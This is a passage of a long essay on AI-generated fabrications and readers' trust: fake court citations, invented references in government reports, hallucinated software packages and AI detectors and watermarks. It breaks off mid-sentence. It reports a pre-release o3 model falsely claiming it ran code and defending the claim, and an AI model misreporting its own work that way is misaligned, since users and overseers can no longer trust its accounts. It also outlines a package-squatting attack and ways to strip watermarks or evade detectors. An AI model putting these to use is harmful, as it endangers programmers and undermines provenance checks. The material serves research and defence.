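Other lawyers' corrections were no better. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case that Vaquill summarizes, a correction removed fake cases from a filing but left in the statements of law they had supported. The court called this a coverup. Techdirt reported in June 2026 that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, replaced a brief containing fake cases with one that contained more of them.

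### Whether sanctions have slowed the growth

The penalty in *Mata* was widely publicized, but it did not stop other lawyers from doing the same. By Vaquill's count, American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, with 361 more by October 2026. Lawyers were also using AI more, so the number might have grown faster without sanctions. In a survey cited in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026), 96% of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

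Penalties are less common and smaller than the well-known cases suggest. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, 116 record a professional sanction and 158 a sum of money. The median sum is $3,000, and some sums include the other side's legal fees. The largest, about $110,000, was in *Couvrette*.

Judges have often linked the size of a penalty to what the lawyer did after someone found the error. A Colorado lawyer noticed before a hearing that he had cited fake cases, kept quiet, and then blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day but did not have to serve most of it. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, decided in February 2026, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. This gives lawyers a strong reason to admit errors quickly but a weaker reason to check their citations beforehand, since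 someone who expects leniency after a prompt apology risks less by not checking.

The number of cases began to fall in 2026. Robert gives Charlotin's figures as 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to November 23. Some of this decline may disappear as Charlotin adds more decisions. His database grew by 150 entries between October 10 and late November but then held only 117 for the whole fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must have been cases from earlier quarters.

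Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, as the guessing view would predict. He also thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. Comparing lawyers with people who represent themselves would help test his explanation. Both groups benefit from better models, but only lawyers can lose their licenses, so a larger fall among lawyers would suggest that sanctions had helped. So far there is little evidence that sanctions have contributed.

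### Government and consultancy reports

A government report has no opposing lawyer with a duty to a client to find mistakes. In three cases, journalists or an outside academic found the mistakes after publication.

In May 2025 a commission led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) report on children's health. The news site NOTUS checked its more than 500 references and found that seven were to studies that did not exist. One reference named the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes as first author of a paper on anxiety in teenagers, but she told NOTUS that she had not written it. Other researchers said that the report had misdescribed their studies. The Washington Post then found that some of the web addresses contained a marker that OpenAI's tools leave behind, which is good evidence that someone had used ChatGPT or a similar product.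 The White House press secretary blamed "formatting issues," and the government replaced the report with a corrected version. The health department said that the report's substance had not changed.

The consultancy Deloitte wrote a report for the Australian government on a computer system that penalizes unemployed people who miss their obligations. The government paid about A$440,000 for the report and published it in mid-2025. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book she had never written. He also found other nonexistent works in the references and an invented quotation from a judge. That October, Deloitte issued a revised version that disclosed the use of an OpenAI model, and it agreed to repay the last installment of its fee.

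The department said that the findings and recommendations still stood. Rudge pointed out that in places the revised report had replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which casts doubt on this. If a claim had rested on a particular source, Deloitte could have supplied the right reference. Needing several new ones suggests that Deloitte had made the claim first and looked for support later, as Bender and her co-authors said models do.

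In April 2026 South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew a draft national policy on AI that he had published for comment weeks earlier. The news site News24 had found that at least six of its 67 academic references were to articles that did not exist. Malatsi thought someone had most likely included AI-generated references without checking them. That June, Hale (2026) reported in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of* that another large consulting firm had published hallucinated material.

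Malatsi's response was the most drastic of the three, but a draft is easier to withdraw than a finished report. The health department and the Australian department both argued that their conclusions still held without some of the references. This can be true. The High Court examined the prosecutor's principles one by one and found nothing wrong with them, but the judges knew the law and could test each principle without *R v J*. Most readers of a government report can't check its conclusions that way, and an assurance from the department that published it is weak evidence.

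### Invented software packages

Programmers usually rely on packages, which are bundles of code that other people have published in registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models that write code often name packages to install, and they can invent these names much as they invent article titles.

In *We Have a Package for You!*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues measured how often language models recommend software packages that do not exist. They had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code in Python and JavaScript, then checked the recommended packages against lists of real ones. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 440,445 (19.7%) were for nonexistent packages. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.6%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so current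 ones may do much better.

An invented article usually remains nonexistent, but anyone can create an invented package. An attack could work like this:

1. The attacker asks a model many ordinary programming questions and notes any packages in its answers that do not exist.
2. He registers one of these names and uploads harmful code under it.
3. The model recommends the same name to a programmer.
4. The programmer installs the package, and the attacker's code runs on her computer.

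The third step depends on the model repeating itself. Spracklen and colleagues chose 500 prompts that had produced invented names and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. An attacker can therefore find many names that a model will suggest again. This repetition also makes it less useful to check a model by asking it about the same thing twice. That check works well for references when the model gives different authors each time.

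The security researcher Bar Lanyado noticed that language models kept recommending a Python package called "huggingface-cli," which did not exist, so he registered a harmless, empty package under that name. It had more than 30,000 downloads in three months, though that figure overstates the number of people deceived because automated systems also copy new packages. Lanyado also found the command to install it in the instructions for a project by the Chinese company Alibaba, which shows that at least one team had passed the name on.

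Once an attacker has registered a name, a search of the registry will find it, so a programmer has to ask who published the package, when, and whether anyone else relies on it. These questions resemble those Goldman's novice asks about an expert. Spracklen and colleagues found that further training could also reduce the errors. It cut DeepSeek Coder's rate from about 16% to under 3%, but the model then wrote worse code.

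### False and true reports of security flaws

Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a free data transfer program that runs on billions of devices. From 2019 his project paid people who reported security flaws. AI made it much easier to write a report that looked professional. One report in May 2025 described a serious flaw in how curl handles a newer web protocol, but it named a function that does not exist.

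Unlike LoDuca, Stenberg's team checked what it was sent. Stenberg estimated in July 2025 that about a fifth of that year's reports were worthless AI-generated text, and that only about 5% of all reports had described real vulnerabilities, compared with more than 15% in earlier years. Each report occupied three or four people for at least half an hour, so ten false reports would take a mostly volunteer team at least 15 hours of work, while the sender might have spent a few minutes. The curl project stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026, hoping that fewer people would send reports they had not checked.

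AI was already producing useful reports by then. In September 2025 Joshua Rogers, a security researcher, sent Stenberg a long list of possible faults he had found with AI code-analysis tools. The list led to about 50 fixes, mostly for ordinary bugs rather than security flaws. In spring 2026 Stenberg said that the worthless reports had nearly stopped and that the project was receiving more good ones than ever, almost all written with AI's help.

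Rejecting every report that AI helped to write would have saved the curl team a lot of time in mid-2025, but the team would have missed dozens of fixes that autumn. This history also counts against a strong form of the imitation view, because whether a program has a fault doesn't depend on the style of the report. The false reports and the good ones both used the vocabulary of security research, but Rogers had looked through his results before sending them, and his tools had examined curl's actual code.

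### Work that a model says it has done

Models sometimes invent details about their own actions. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3, which was released in April 2025. In *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues report that the model often wrote that it had run code, although it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation it wrote that it had done a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT and copied the results into its answer.

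The model also defended such claims when questioned. When asked for a large prime number, it gave one and described tests it had supposedly run. When told that the number was not prime, it attributed the error to a copying mistake. Schwartz had a similar experience with *Varghese*. In both cases the user checked the model's claim by asking the model itself, which had only more generated text to draw on.

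Chowdhury and colleagues found this behavior more often in OpenAI's reasoning models than in GPT-4o. They suggest that training which rewards right answers may teach a model to sound sure of its method. They also point out that these models could not see their earlier reasoning once a new turn in the conversation began. When someone asks how it reached an answer, a model may therefore have no record to draw on and produce a plausible account instead. If this explanation is right, the claims are also guesses, but about the model itself. A log of the programs the model actually ran would have shown that they were false, whereas a search of the web or a library would not.

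### Experts who do not exist

News articles quote experts for much the same reason scholars cite articles, and a model can invent the expert as well as the article. In June 2026 Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, wrote on Techdirt that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five EFF experts in two months, none of whom existed. One of them, "Sarah Chen," had an ordinary name, a plausible employer and a quotation, which is about all most readers learn about an expert in a news story. Real EFF staff regularly appear in USA Today, a different publication.

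Richman attributes the quotations to AI, which he says such sites use because it costs less than journalists. He does not show how the site produced them, and a person could have made them up. EFF could tell immediately whether the people quoted worked there, but a reader would have to find a list of its staff, and a missing name might only mean that the person had left.

### Who noticed and who did not

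These invented references were convincing because they were specific and had the right form, but the same details made them easy to expose. The docket number given for *Varghese* belonged to a different case, and Keyes could simply say that she had not written the paper attributed to her. A vaguer claim, such as that courts have often allowed more time after a bankruptcy, would have persuaded fewer people but given Avianca's lawyers nothing to look up.

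In most of the cases, someone with a duty to check had relied on someone else. LoDuca trusted Schwartz, who trusted ChatGPT. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed a decision whose written record cited *R v J*, and the Australian government published what Deloitte gave it. Hardwig accepted long chains of trust like these provided that they ended with a person who had the evidence, but these seem to have ended with a program that did not have it. Each approval made the text look better supported than it was.

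The people who noticed invented sources were usually opponents in a lawsuit, researchers who saw their own or a colleague's name, or journalists looking for mistakes in a controversial report. An invented source is much less likely to be noticed in a routine document that nobody is contesting, or when nobody involved has heard of the people it names. The documented cases are therefore a biased sample. They probably include too many famous institutions and invented sources, and too few real sources cited for claims they don't make.

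## Whether readers can tell sound text from unsound

Most readers do not know the field and have no special reason to look up the sources, so they must judge a text largely by what is on the page. All three views depend on how well readers can do so. If models imitate expertise, readers need to notice when the substance is missing. If errors are guesses, expressions of doubt in a model's output help only readers who take them seriously. Under the accountability view, authors must be able to spot the mistakes in a draft before they sign it.

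### Style and credibility before language models

Psychologists studied the effect of style on credibility long before chatbots. For *The Doctor Fox Lecture* (1973), Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly coached an actor to give a lively lecture full of contradictions, invented words and irrelevant remarks. They introduced him to audiences of educators and mental health professionals as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an expert on mathematics and human behavior. The 55 listeners gave the lecture mostly favorable ratings. Nobody heard a sound lecture for comparison, so the experiment could not show how much of the approval was due to the actor's style.

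Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad showed the original recording to several groups of students in 2014 and got similarly favorable ratings. They also asked the students directly whether they had learned anything, and found that the students had enjoyed the lecture but didn't think it had taught them much. This finding doesn't support the usual interpretation of the ratings, because it shows that an audience can approve of a speaker and still notice that he has said very little.

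A 2008 experiment by Deena Weisberg and colleagues is closer to the problem that chatbots pose. The researchers gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with either a good explanation or a circular one. Some versions also mentioned brain areas, which added nothing to the explanation. People with no training in neuroscience, and students taking a course in it, found the circular explanations more satisfying when they mentioned the brain, but experts did not. The irrelevant detail weakened the untrained group's judgment, though they still preferred good explanations to circular ones overall.

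Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found the same effect in 2015. A related claim, that pictures of brains make an argument more convincing, has much weaker support. In 2013, Robert Michael and colleagues found that such pictures had little or no effect in ten experiments with nearly 2,000 people. There is better evidence that irrelevant technical language makes an argument more convincing, and a language model can supply such language on any subject.

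### Confidence in a model's answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people judge a model's answers from its explanations. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. In the first experiment, 122 Americans each saw 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right. They could not see the probabilities the model had assigned to its answers.

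On the multiple-choice questions, people's estimates were mostly too high. To measure such errors, the researchers sorted the estimates into bins of similar confidence and compared the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of estimates in each bin:

ECE = Σ (estimates in bin / all estimates) × |average confidence in bin − accuracy in bin|.

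When people judged how likely GPT-3.5's answers were to be right, their error was about 0.29. Someone who gave every answer an 80% chance of being right, when half were right, would have an error of 0.30. People who thought they knew the topic well had almost the same error as people who did not.

The choice of questions may explain part of this overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions to cover the whole range of the models' confidence, including many that were hard for the models. GPT-3.5 got 55% of them right and PaLM 2 got 50%. Participants who expected a chatbot to do better may have been right about chatbots in general, even though their estimates were too high for this set.

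People were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, which the selection does not explain. When one right and one wrong answer were paired at random, people gave the right one the higher estimate only 59 or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own probabilities favored the right answer 75 to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information about reliability that the models' explanations did not convey. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar gap inside small models, where weak signals for declining to answer often did not affect the output.

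In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure they sounded. The long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version stated only the answer and the model's confidence in it. People were more confident in longer explanations but no better at picking out the right answers. Across the three models, the figure for random pairs was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the bare statement, and the evidence favored no real difference.

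People were least confident in answers that began with "I am not sure" and most confident in those that began with "I am sure." Steyvers and colleagues used data from their second experiment to estimate what would happen if a model's wording always matched its own confidence. They kept only the ratings in which the two happened to match, such as when a doubtful opening came before an answer to which the model gave a low probability. In these cases, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

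This is encouraging for the guessing view because it suggests that readers would use honest statements of doubt if models made them. But matched wording did not improve people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions. Over both experiments with GPT-3.5, people got 51% right and the model got 52%. When people rejected an answer from either model, their replacement was right 33% of the time, while the rejected answer was right 39% of the time. People who learn that an answer is doubtful still need a way to find a better one, and in the experiment they had only their own knowledge and the model's explanation.

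### Inaccurate medical advice

Doctors' advice is a useful comparison because patients already rely on it without being able to check it. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3 answer 150 questions that people had asked doctors on the website HealthTap. Four physicians assessed the accuracy of GPT-3's answers. The researchers chose 30 of GPT-3's accurate answers, 30 of its inaccurate ones and 30 answers from the HealthTap doctors. In the main experiment, 96 people without medical expertise each rated ten answers without being told their source.

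| Answer | Share of ratings that called it valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Willingness to follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, accurate | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, inaccurate | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

People rated GPT-3's inaccurate answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, with no statistically significant differences between the two. They rated its accurate answers slightly higher than its inaccurate ones, but a reader who trusted every answer rated 4 or above would have accepted a lot of bad advice.

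Some of the answers labeled "inaccurate" were doubtful rather than wrong, because an answer could get that label if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said it was accurate. The doctors' answers were also often hard to read. One about taping a football player's fingers was full of typing errors and had an unclosed parenthesis. People said they understood the doctors' answers less well than GPT-3's, so the comparison partly measures how clearly the answers were written.

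That is a reason to be careful with the finding that people "over trust" AI, but it is also how the harm could occur. When asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure a patient's subcutaneous emphysema (air trapped under the skin), a doctor said no and explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat with a drainage tube. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. Its answer is short and easy to follow and sounds suitably cautious, but a patient would need to know some medicine to see what is wrong with it. The non-physicists on Collins's team had the same difficulty with fluent answers about fringe physics.

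### Citations that do not support the claim

Readers could catch such errors by checking the citations, but they seldom open them. A citation's relevance might still affect their opinion of an answer, since a title or web address can look wrong. Two large collections of votes provide evidence on whether it does.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, set up a website where people asked their own questions and got answers from two unnamed models with web search. In seven weeks the site collected about 12,000 votes for the better answer. The researchers analyzed the votes with a Bradley-Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from the results of paired contests, to which they added features of the answers. In simplified form:

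log odds that users prefer A to B = strength of A's model − strength of B's model + β × (A's feature − B's feature).

A positive β means that users tended to prefer answers with more of the feature. β was 0.21 for the number of citations and 0.33 for length. To see whether relevance mattered, the researchers had a language model compare claims with the cited web pages in about 800 conversations. β was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. If two models are equally strong, a one-unit difference in either raises the chance of winning from 50% to about 57%. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

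Users therefore seem to have given irrelevant citations almost as much credit as relevant ones. In the examples the researchers examined, the irrelevant citations led to sources on neighboring topics or supported claims that went slightly beyond what the source said. A reader would have to open the page to notice. The random links in Ding and colleagues' experiment were more obviously mismatched, and people did trust answers with those links less.

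Researchers voting on scientific answers behaved differently from Search Arena's voters. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 20,000 votes on a similar website, where models answered from published papers. The 102 researchers in the first phase had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour of training. Voters favored answers with supporting citations (β = +0.155) and disfavored those with citations that were irrelevant or contradicted the claim (β = −0.154). The number of citations hardly mattered (β = 0.039), and length (β = 0.141) mattered less than on Search Arena.

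The two teams processed their data differently, so the opposite signs of their figures for bad citations are more informative than the sizes. SciArena's figure also combines irrelevant and contradicting citations. It could be negative because researchers disliked the contradictions, even if they did not mind irrelevant sources.

In August 2026 Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalyzed 12,249 of the SciArena votes along with 169 votes from a smaller collection, ResearchQA, in which people with or working toward doctorates compared answers. They separated the number of citations from their diversity, which they measured as

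−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of an answer's citations that go to source i. Four citations to four different papers score 2, while three to one paper and one to another score about 0.8. On SciArena, an increase of one standard deviation in diversity raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, and the same increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5 points. In other words, researchers preferred a range of sources but not a pile of references. This may also explain why the original analysis found almost no effect of citation count, since it did not separate the two.

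ResearchQA showed the same pattern, with larger effects. Its answers had numbered citations and a reference list, but sometimes a number had no entry in the list or an entry was never cited in the text. Such mismatches lowered an answer's chance of winning by 10.1 points. This is good evidence that the judges looked at the references, but weaker evidence that they used their expertise, since anyone can notice a mismatch without knowing the subject.

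Expertise is still a plausible reason for the difference between the two websites. A researcher who knows the literature can tell without opening a cited paper that it is about something else, much as Weisberg's experts saw that the brain areas explained nothing. But unlike Search Arena's voters, SciArena's were judging scientific answers, where a poor citation is a more serious fault than in a restaurant recommendation, and many had been trained for the task. The data are correlational, so they can't separate these explanations. A study could separate them by showing the same scientific answers to specialists and to other careful readers.

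Developers train models on people's choices between answers, so these preferences also affect what models write. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this may be why models give long, confident explanations. If voters also prefer answers with irrelevant citations, training on their votes could teach a model to add more.

### Sources and visible contradictions

Some changes to an answer do help readers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 Americans hard yes-or-no and either-or questions, along with answers from an imaginary AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The researchers recorded how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

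| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the answer, they agreed more with wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both kinds of answer. Sources were more useful because they raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones.

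The best version depends on how often the model is right. With Theta's 50% accuracy, people did best with sources alone, getting 52.6% of the questions right, compared with 51.5% when they had both sources and an explanation. If a model were right 90% of the time and people reacted in the same way, they would get about 74% right with both and 69% with sources alone. Adding the explanation helps once the model is right more than about 57% of the time. A developer of an accurate model therefore has a reason to keep explanations, even though they make its errors more convincing.

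Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not click. The gap may partly reflect who chose to click. Even people who opened a source were usually wrong on these questions, although all the sources were real and generally accurate.

Readers can spot a contradiction within an answer without clicking a link. Three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contained facts that conflicted with its answer. One answer, for instance, was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts roughly half of them there. People still agreed with 69.7% of these answers, compared with 83.3% of wrong answers whose explanations were consistent.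 Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random, so these three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Warnings and claim-by-claim checks

A system could also tell readers how well its sources support an answer. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) asked crowd workers which of two answers they trusted more, where one had better support or covered the topic more fully. They chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons. After seeing a truthful note about each answer, such as a warning that nobody could trace the answer to a source, they chose the better one in 165.

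The notes clearly helped, but they nearly gave away the solution, and people still failed to prefer the better answer 45% of the time. Some wrote that the weaker answer was clearer or gave more practical advice. Only 21 people took part, and six of them supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons, so the exact figures aren't very reliable.

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built *PaperTrail*, a tool that divides a model's answer into separate claims, matches each one with evidence in the source papers, and marks claims that lack support. It also lists points in the papers that the answer left out. They tested it with 26 researchers and engineers at NASA, who edited two drafts of about 300 words that a model had written about papers on Mars exploration. Each person edited one draft with PaperTrail and the other with a simpler system that linked sentences to source passages.

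Average trust in the model was 3.68 out of 7 with PaperTrail and 4.22 with the simpler system, a statistically significant difference. Reliance on its text did not measurably change. The researchers calculated reliance as

1 − (word edits needed to turn the draft into the final text / number of words in the longer version),

after removing common words such as "the." A score of 1 means that someone left the draft alone. The averages were 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it.

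Some comments suggest that people distrusted the draft and used it anyway. The researchers had suggested about 20 minutes per task, the system was slow, and one participant wrote that the time limit made them depend on the AI more. People also found PaperTrail harder to use. But the reliance score is weak evidence that people used the draft despite distrusting it, because it counts edits, not errors. If 150 words of a draft counted toward the score and someone corrected three wrong numbers, the score would fall only from 1 to 0.98. Someone who checked every claim and found the draft sound would score the same as someone who checked nothing. The study also had so few participants that it could have missed a moderate change in behavior.

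### Limits of short experiments

Most of these participants had little to lose. Kim and colleagues paid $3.75 for a session that typically took 15 minutes, and participants earned the same whether they hurried or opened every link. Shekar's participants imagined being patients, but they did not have the symptoms and would not be taking the medicine. People with a real illness or a real deadline may check more carefully. Kim and colleagues also watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT. These people clicked on sources much more often than the online participants (64% against 26%), though being watched may have encouraged them.

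Higher stakes do not guarantee more care. The lawyers in *Mata* had their reputations at risk and still cited cases they had not read, and the NASA researchers were professionals doing a familiar kind of work. Time and ability also limit how much readers check, whatever the stakes.

The experiments also gave people no chance to learn from experience. Someone who uses a chatbot for months may discover which subjects it gets wrong, the kind of track record Goldman valued. She may also see so few errors that she stops looking for them. Theta was wrong on half the questions, far more often than a good current model would be on similar questions, and a 15-minute experiment can't show how people behave when mistakes are rare.

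Kim and colleagues point out that fake sources could do harm by making a wrong answer look more trustworthy, but their experiment used only real sources and so did not test this. A reader who clicks on a fabricated reference might become suspicious of the whole answer, but the 189 people who never clicked would have had no such warning.

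## Whether authorship can be known, and what it tells a reader

Readers who can't judge a text by its content might try to judge it by its origin, and trust people's writing more than a machine's. This would help only if they could find out who or what wrote the text, and if they could infer from that how likely it was to be true.

### How detectors work

A detector is a program that scores how likely it is that a language model wrote a text. Some detectors, such as GPTZero, measure how surprising the word choices are and how much this varies across the text. Others, such as Pangram and Originality.ai, are classifiers trained on examples of human and machine writing.

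Anyone who uses a detector needs a threshold, τ, and treats a text with a score s of at least τ as machine-written. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, define the two errors this can produce:

false positive rate = P(s ≥ τ, given that a person wrote the text)

false negative rate = P(s < τ, given that a model wrote the text).

Raising a detector's threshold reduces false accusations but leaves more machine text undetected. Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution decide what false positive rate it will tolerate, then set each detector's threshold to stay below it. They tested four detectors on 1,992 passages that people wrote before 2020 and on matching passages from four models. Only Pangram could keep false positives within 0.5% and still catch nearly all the machine text. An older open-source detector often did no better than chance, and the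 Becker Friedman Institute's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a summary of the study, reports that open-source tools misclassified up to 78% of human text. Because detectors differ so much, a general claim that they work or don't work is of little use without the name of the detector.

Epoch AI, a research institute, tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on 495 human passages of about 500 words, all from before ChatGPT. For comparison, three leading models each read five passages by a particular author and wrote a new piece in that author's style, on a subject of the model's choice. Each model then wrote a second piece on that subject from a short prompt that did not mention style.

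| Detector | Human text flagged | Plain AI text missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 4% | 0% | 18% | 29% |

The low false positive rates are impressive, although a detector with a true rate of about half a percent could still make no mistakes on 495 passages. The results for science matter most to readers of expert text. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations, and imitating someone's style took only a few sample passages and an instruction.

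### Edited and disguised text

In much real writing, a person drafts a text and a model revises it, or the other way round. Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested the detectors Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts from four fields and on versions that a Gemini model had rewritten. Neither detector flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. When the model had only the abstract and instructions to improve its prose, Pangram flagged 64% of its rewrites of these older abstracts and GPTZero flagged 38%. For abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%.

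Karr and colleagues see this as a risk to honest authors who use AI only to polish their language. But the detectors correctly detected that a model had changed the wording, and the instructions allowed much more than grammar corrections. The detectors can't show whose ideas the text contains, which is usually what a university wants to know.

The researchers then ran the texts through a "humanizer," a program that rewrites text to evade detectors. Afterwards, the detectors flagged no more than 4% of the machine-written versions. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had found that Pangram still caught most text from a different humanizer. Both results can be right, because the makers of detectors and humanizers keep updating their products in response to each other.

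Even human editing can change a detector's result. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compares 135,389 academic texts before and after professional editing, and reports that the same edits raised some detectors' scores and lowered others'. Detectors also disagree about published work. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports running GPTZero on 1,000 articles that Pangram had already classified. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, and in 108 of these Pangram had detected AI and GPTZero had not.

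Some detectors have a "mixed" category for such cases, but it is less reliable. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that GPTZero rarely labeled essays from before ChatGPT as AI, but its false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels and low-confidence verdicts. *SnapJudge* (2026) describes a newer detector that better separates polished text from generated text. In its developers' tests, it classed at least 90% of model-written reviews as AI-generated, but no more than 3% of human reviews that a model had polished. If independent tests confirm these results, they would remove much of Karr's objection.

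### People who recognize a model's style

Some people can recognize machine-written text without software. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine people to read articles of under 1,000 words, half by journalists and half by models. The four who did not use language models for writing identified 57% of the machine-written articles but also mistook 52% of the human ones for AI writing. They were close to guessing, although their confidence averaged 4 out of 5.

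The other five often used models for writing and editing. They judged 300 articles, and their majority verdict was wrong about only one. They knew which words models overused at the time, such as "testament" and "crucial," and noticed formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. The other readers suspected any unusual word and wrongly took correct grammar as a sign of a human author.

An individual expert is much less reliable than the group. One of the five detected only 17% of the articles by o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model, and none of the articles it had written to sound human. Another wrongly flagged 23% of the human articles in the final batch. Russell and colleagues had recruited four of the five because they resembled an early participant who did very well, so the result shows what a carefully chosen panel can do. The models date from 2024, and later ones may write differently.

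Familiarity with AI is not enough to identify machine-written text. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) tested 69 people who had training in machine learning and had used language models. The participants could not reliably tell which abstracts a small Llama model had written or edited, though they too were confident. Abstracts are short and follow a standard form, so they offer fewer clues than magazine articles.

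### Watermarks and labels

A developer can make its model's text easier to identify by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern that readers can't see. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and" and could continue with either "overcast" or "grey." Normally, a random number determines which word the model picks. With the watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words determine it instead. Someone with the key can later check whether the word choices in a text fit the key unusually well.

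*Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) also covers the simpler "green list" method, where the statistics are easiest to see. For example, the key might mark half of the possible words as green at each point, and the model would favor those. A person writing 200 words without the key would pick about 100 green ones, usually between 86 and 114, and would be very unlikely to reach 130 by chance.

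A watermark works only where the model can choose between many words, so it is weak in short texts and in factual passages where only one word is right. That includes references, since a model can't swap an author's surname for a synonym. Editing can also remove the watermark. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that by OpenAI's own figures, the company detected about 80% of 200-token passages at a target false positive rate of 1%, but only 17% after someone changed a quarter of the words. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on December 2, 2026, reports detection of 91 to 95% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, also in the developer's own tests.

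An independent test, *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026), had much worse results. It covered public versions of three methods, including SynthID, the Google DeepMind method on which Claude's watermark is based. The SynthID version detected its mark in 20% of the texts that carried it and wrongly flagged 5.4% of human-written ones, including a standard typing-test sentence. Paraphrasing removed the mark from 58 of the 59 texts in which it had been detectable. The companies' own systems may well do better, but few outsiders can check. Anthropic offers its detector only to selected organizations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and educational institutions, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

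More text will carry such marks, because EU law has required them since August 2, 2026. Systems already on the market had until December 2 (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). Coverage will still be patchy. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In*, reports that Anthropic marks text worldwide, while OpenAI said in October that it would mark ChatGPT's text in the EU and make marking opt-in for other software that uses its models through its API. Each company's key also detects only text from its own models.

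Developers can instead attach a provenance label, a signed note in a file's metadata that records which program made or processed the file. Anthropic and camera makers use an open standard called C2PA for this. Unlike a watermark, the label does not depend on statistics, but taking a screenshot or changing the file's format removes it.

Neither a watermark nor a label shows how much a model contributed. Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. A translation also carries the mark, even if every idea in it is the original author's.

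### What a detector's verdict is worth

Even an accurate detector gives a verdict whose value depends on how much machine text is in circulation. Suppose that a detector catches 95% of machine text and wrongly flags 1% of human text, and that models wrote 10% of the texts it checks. Then

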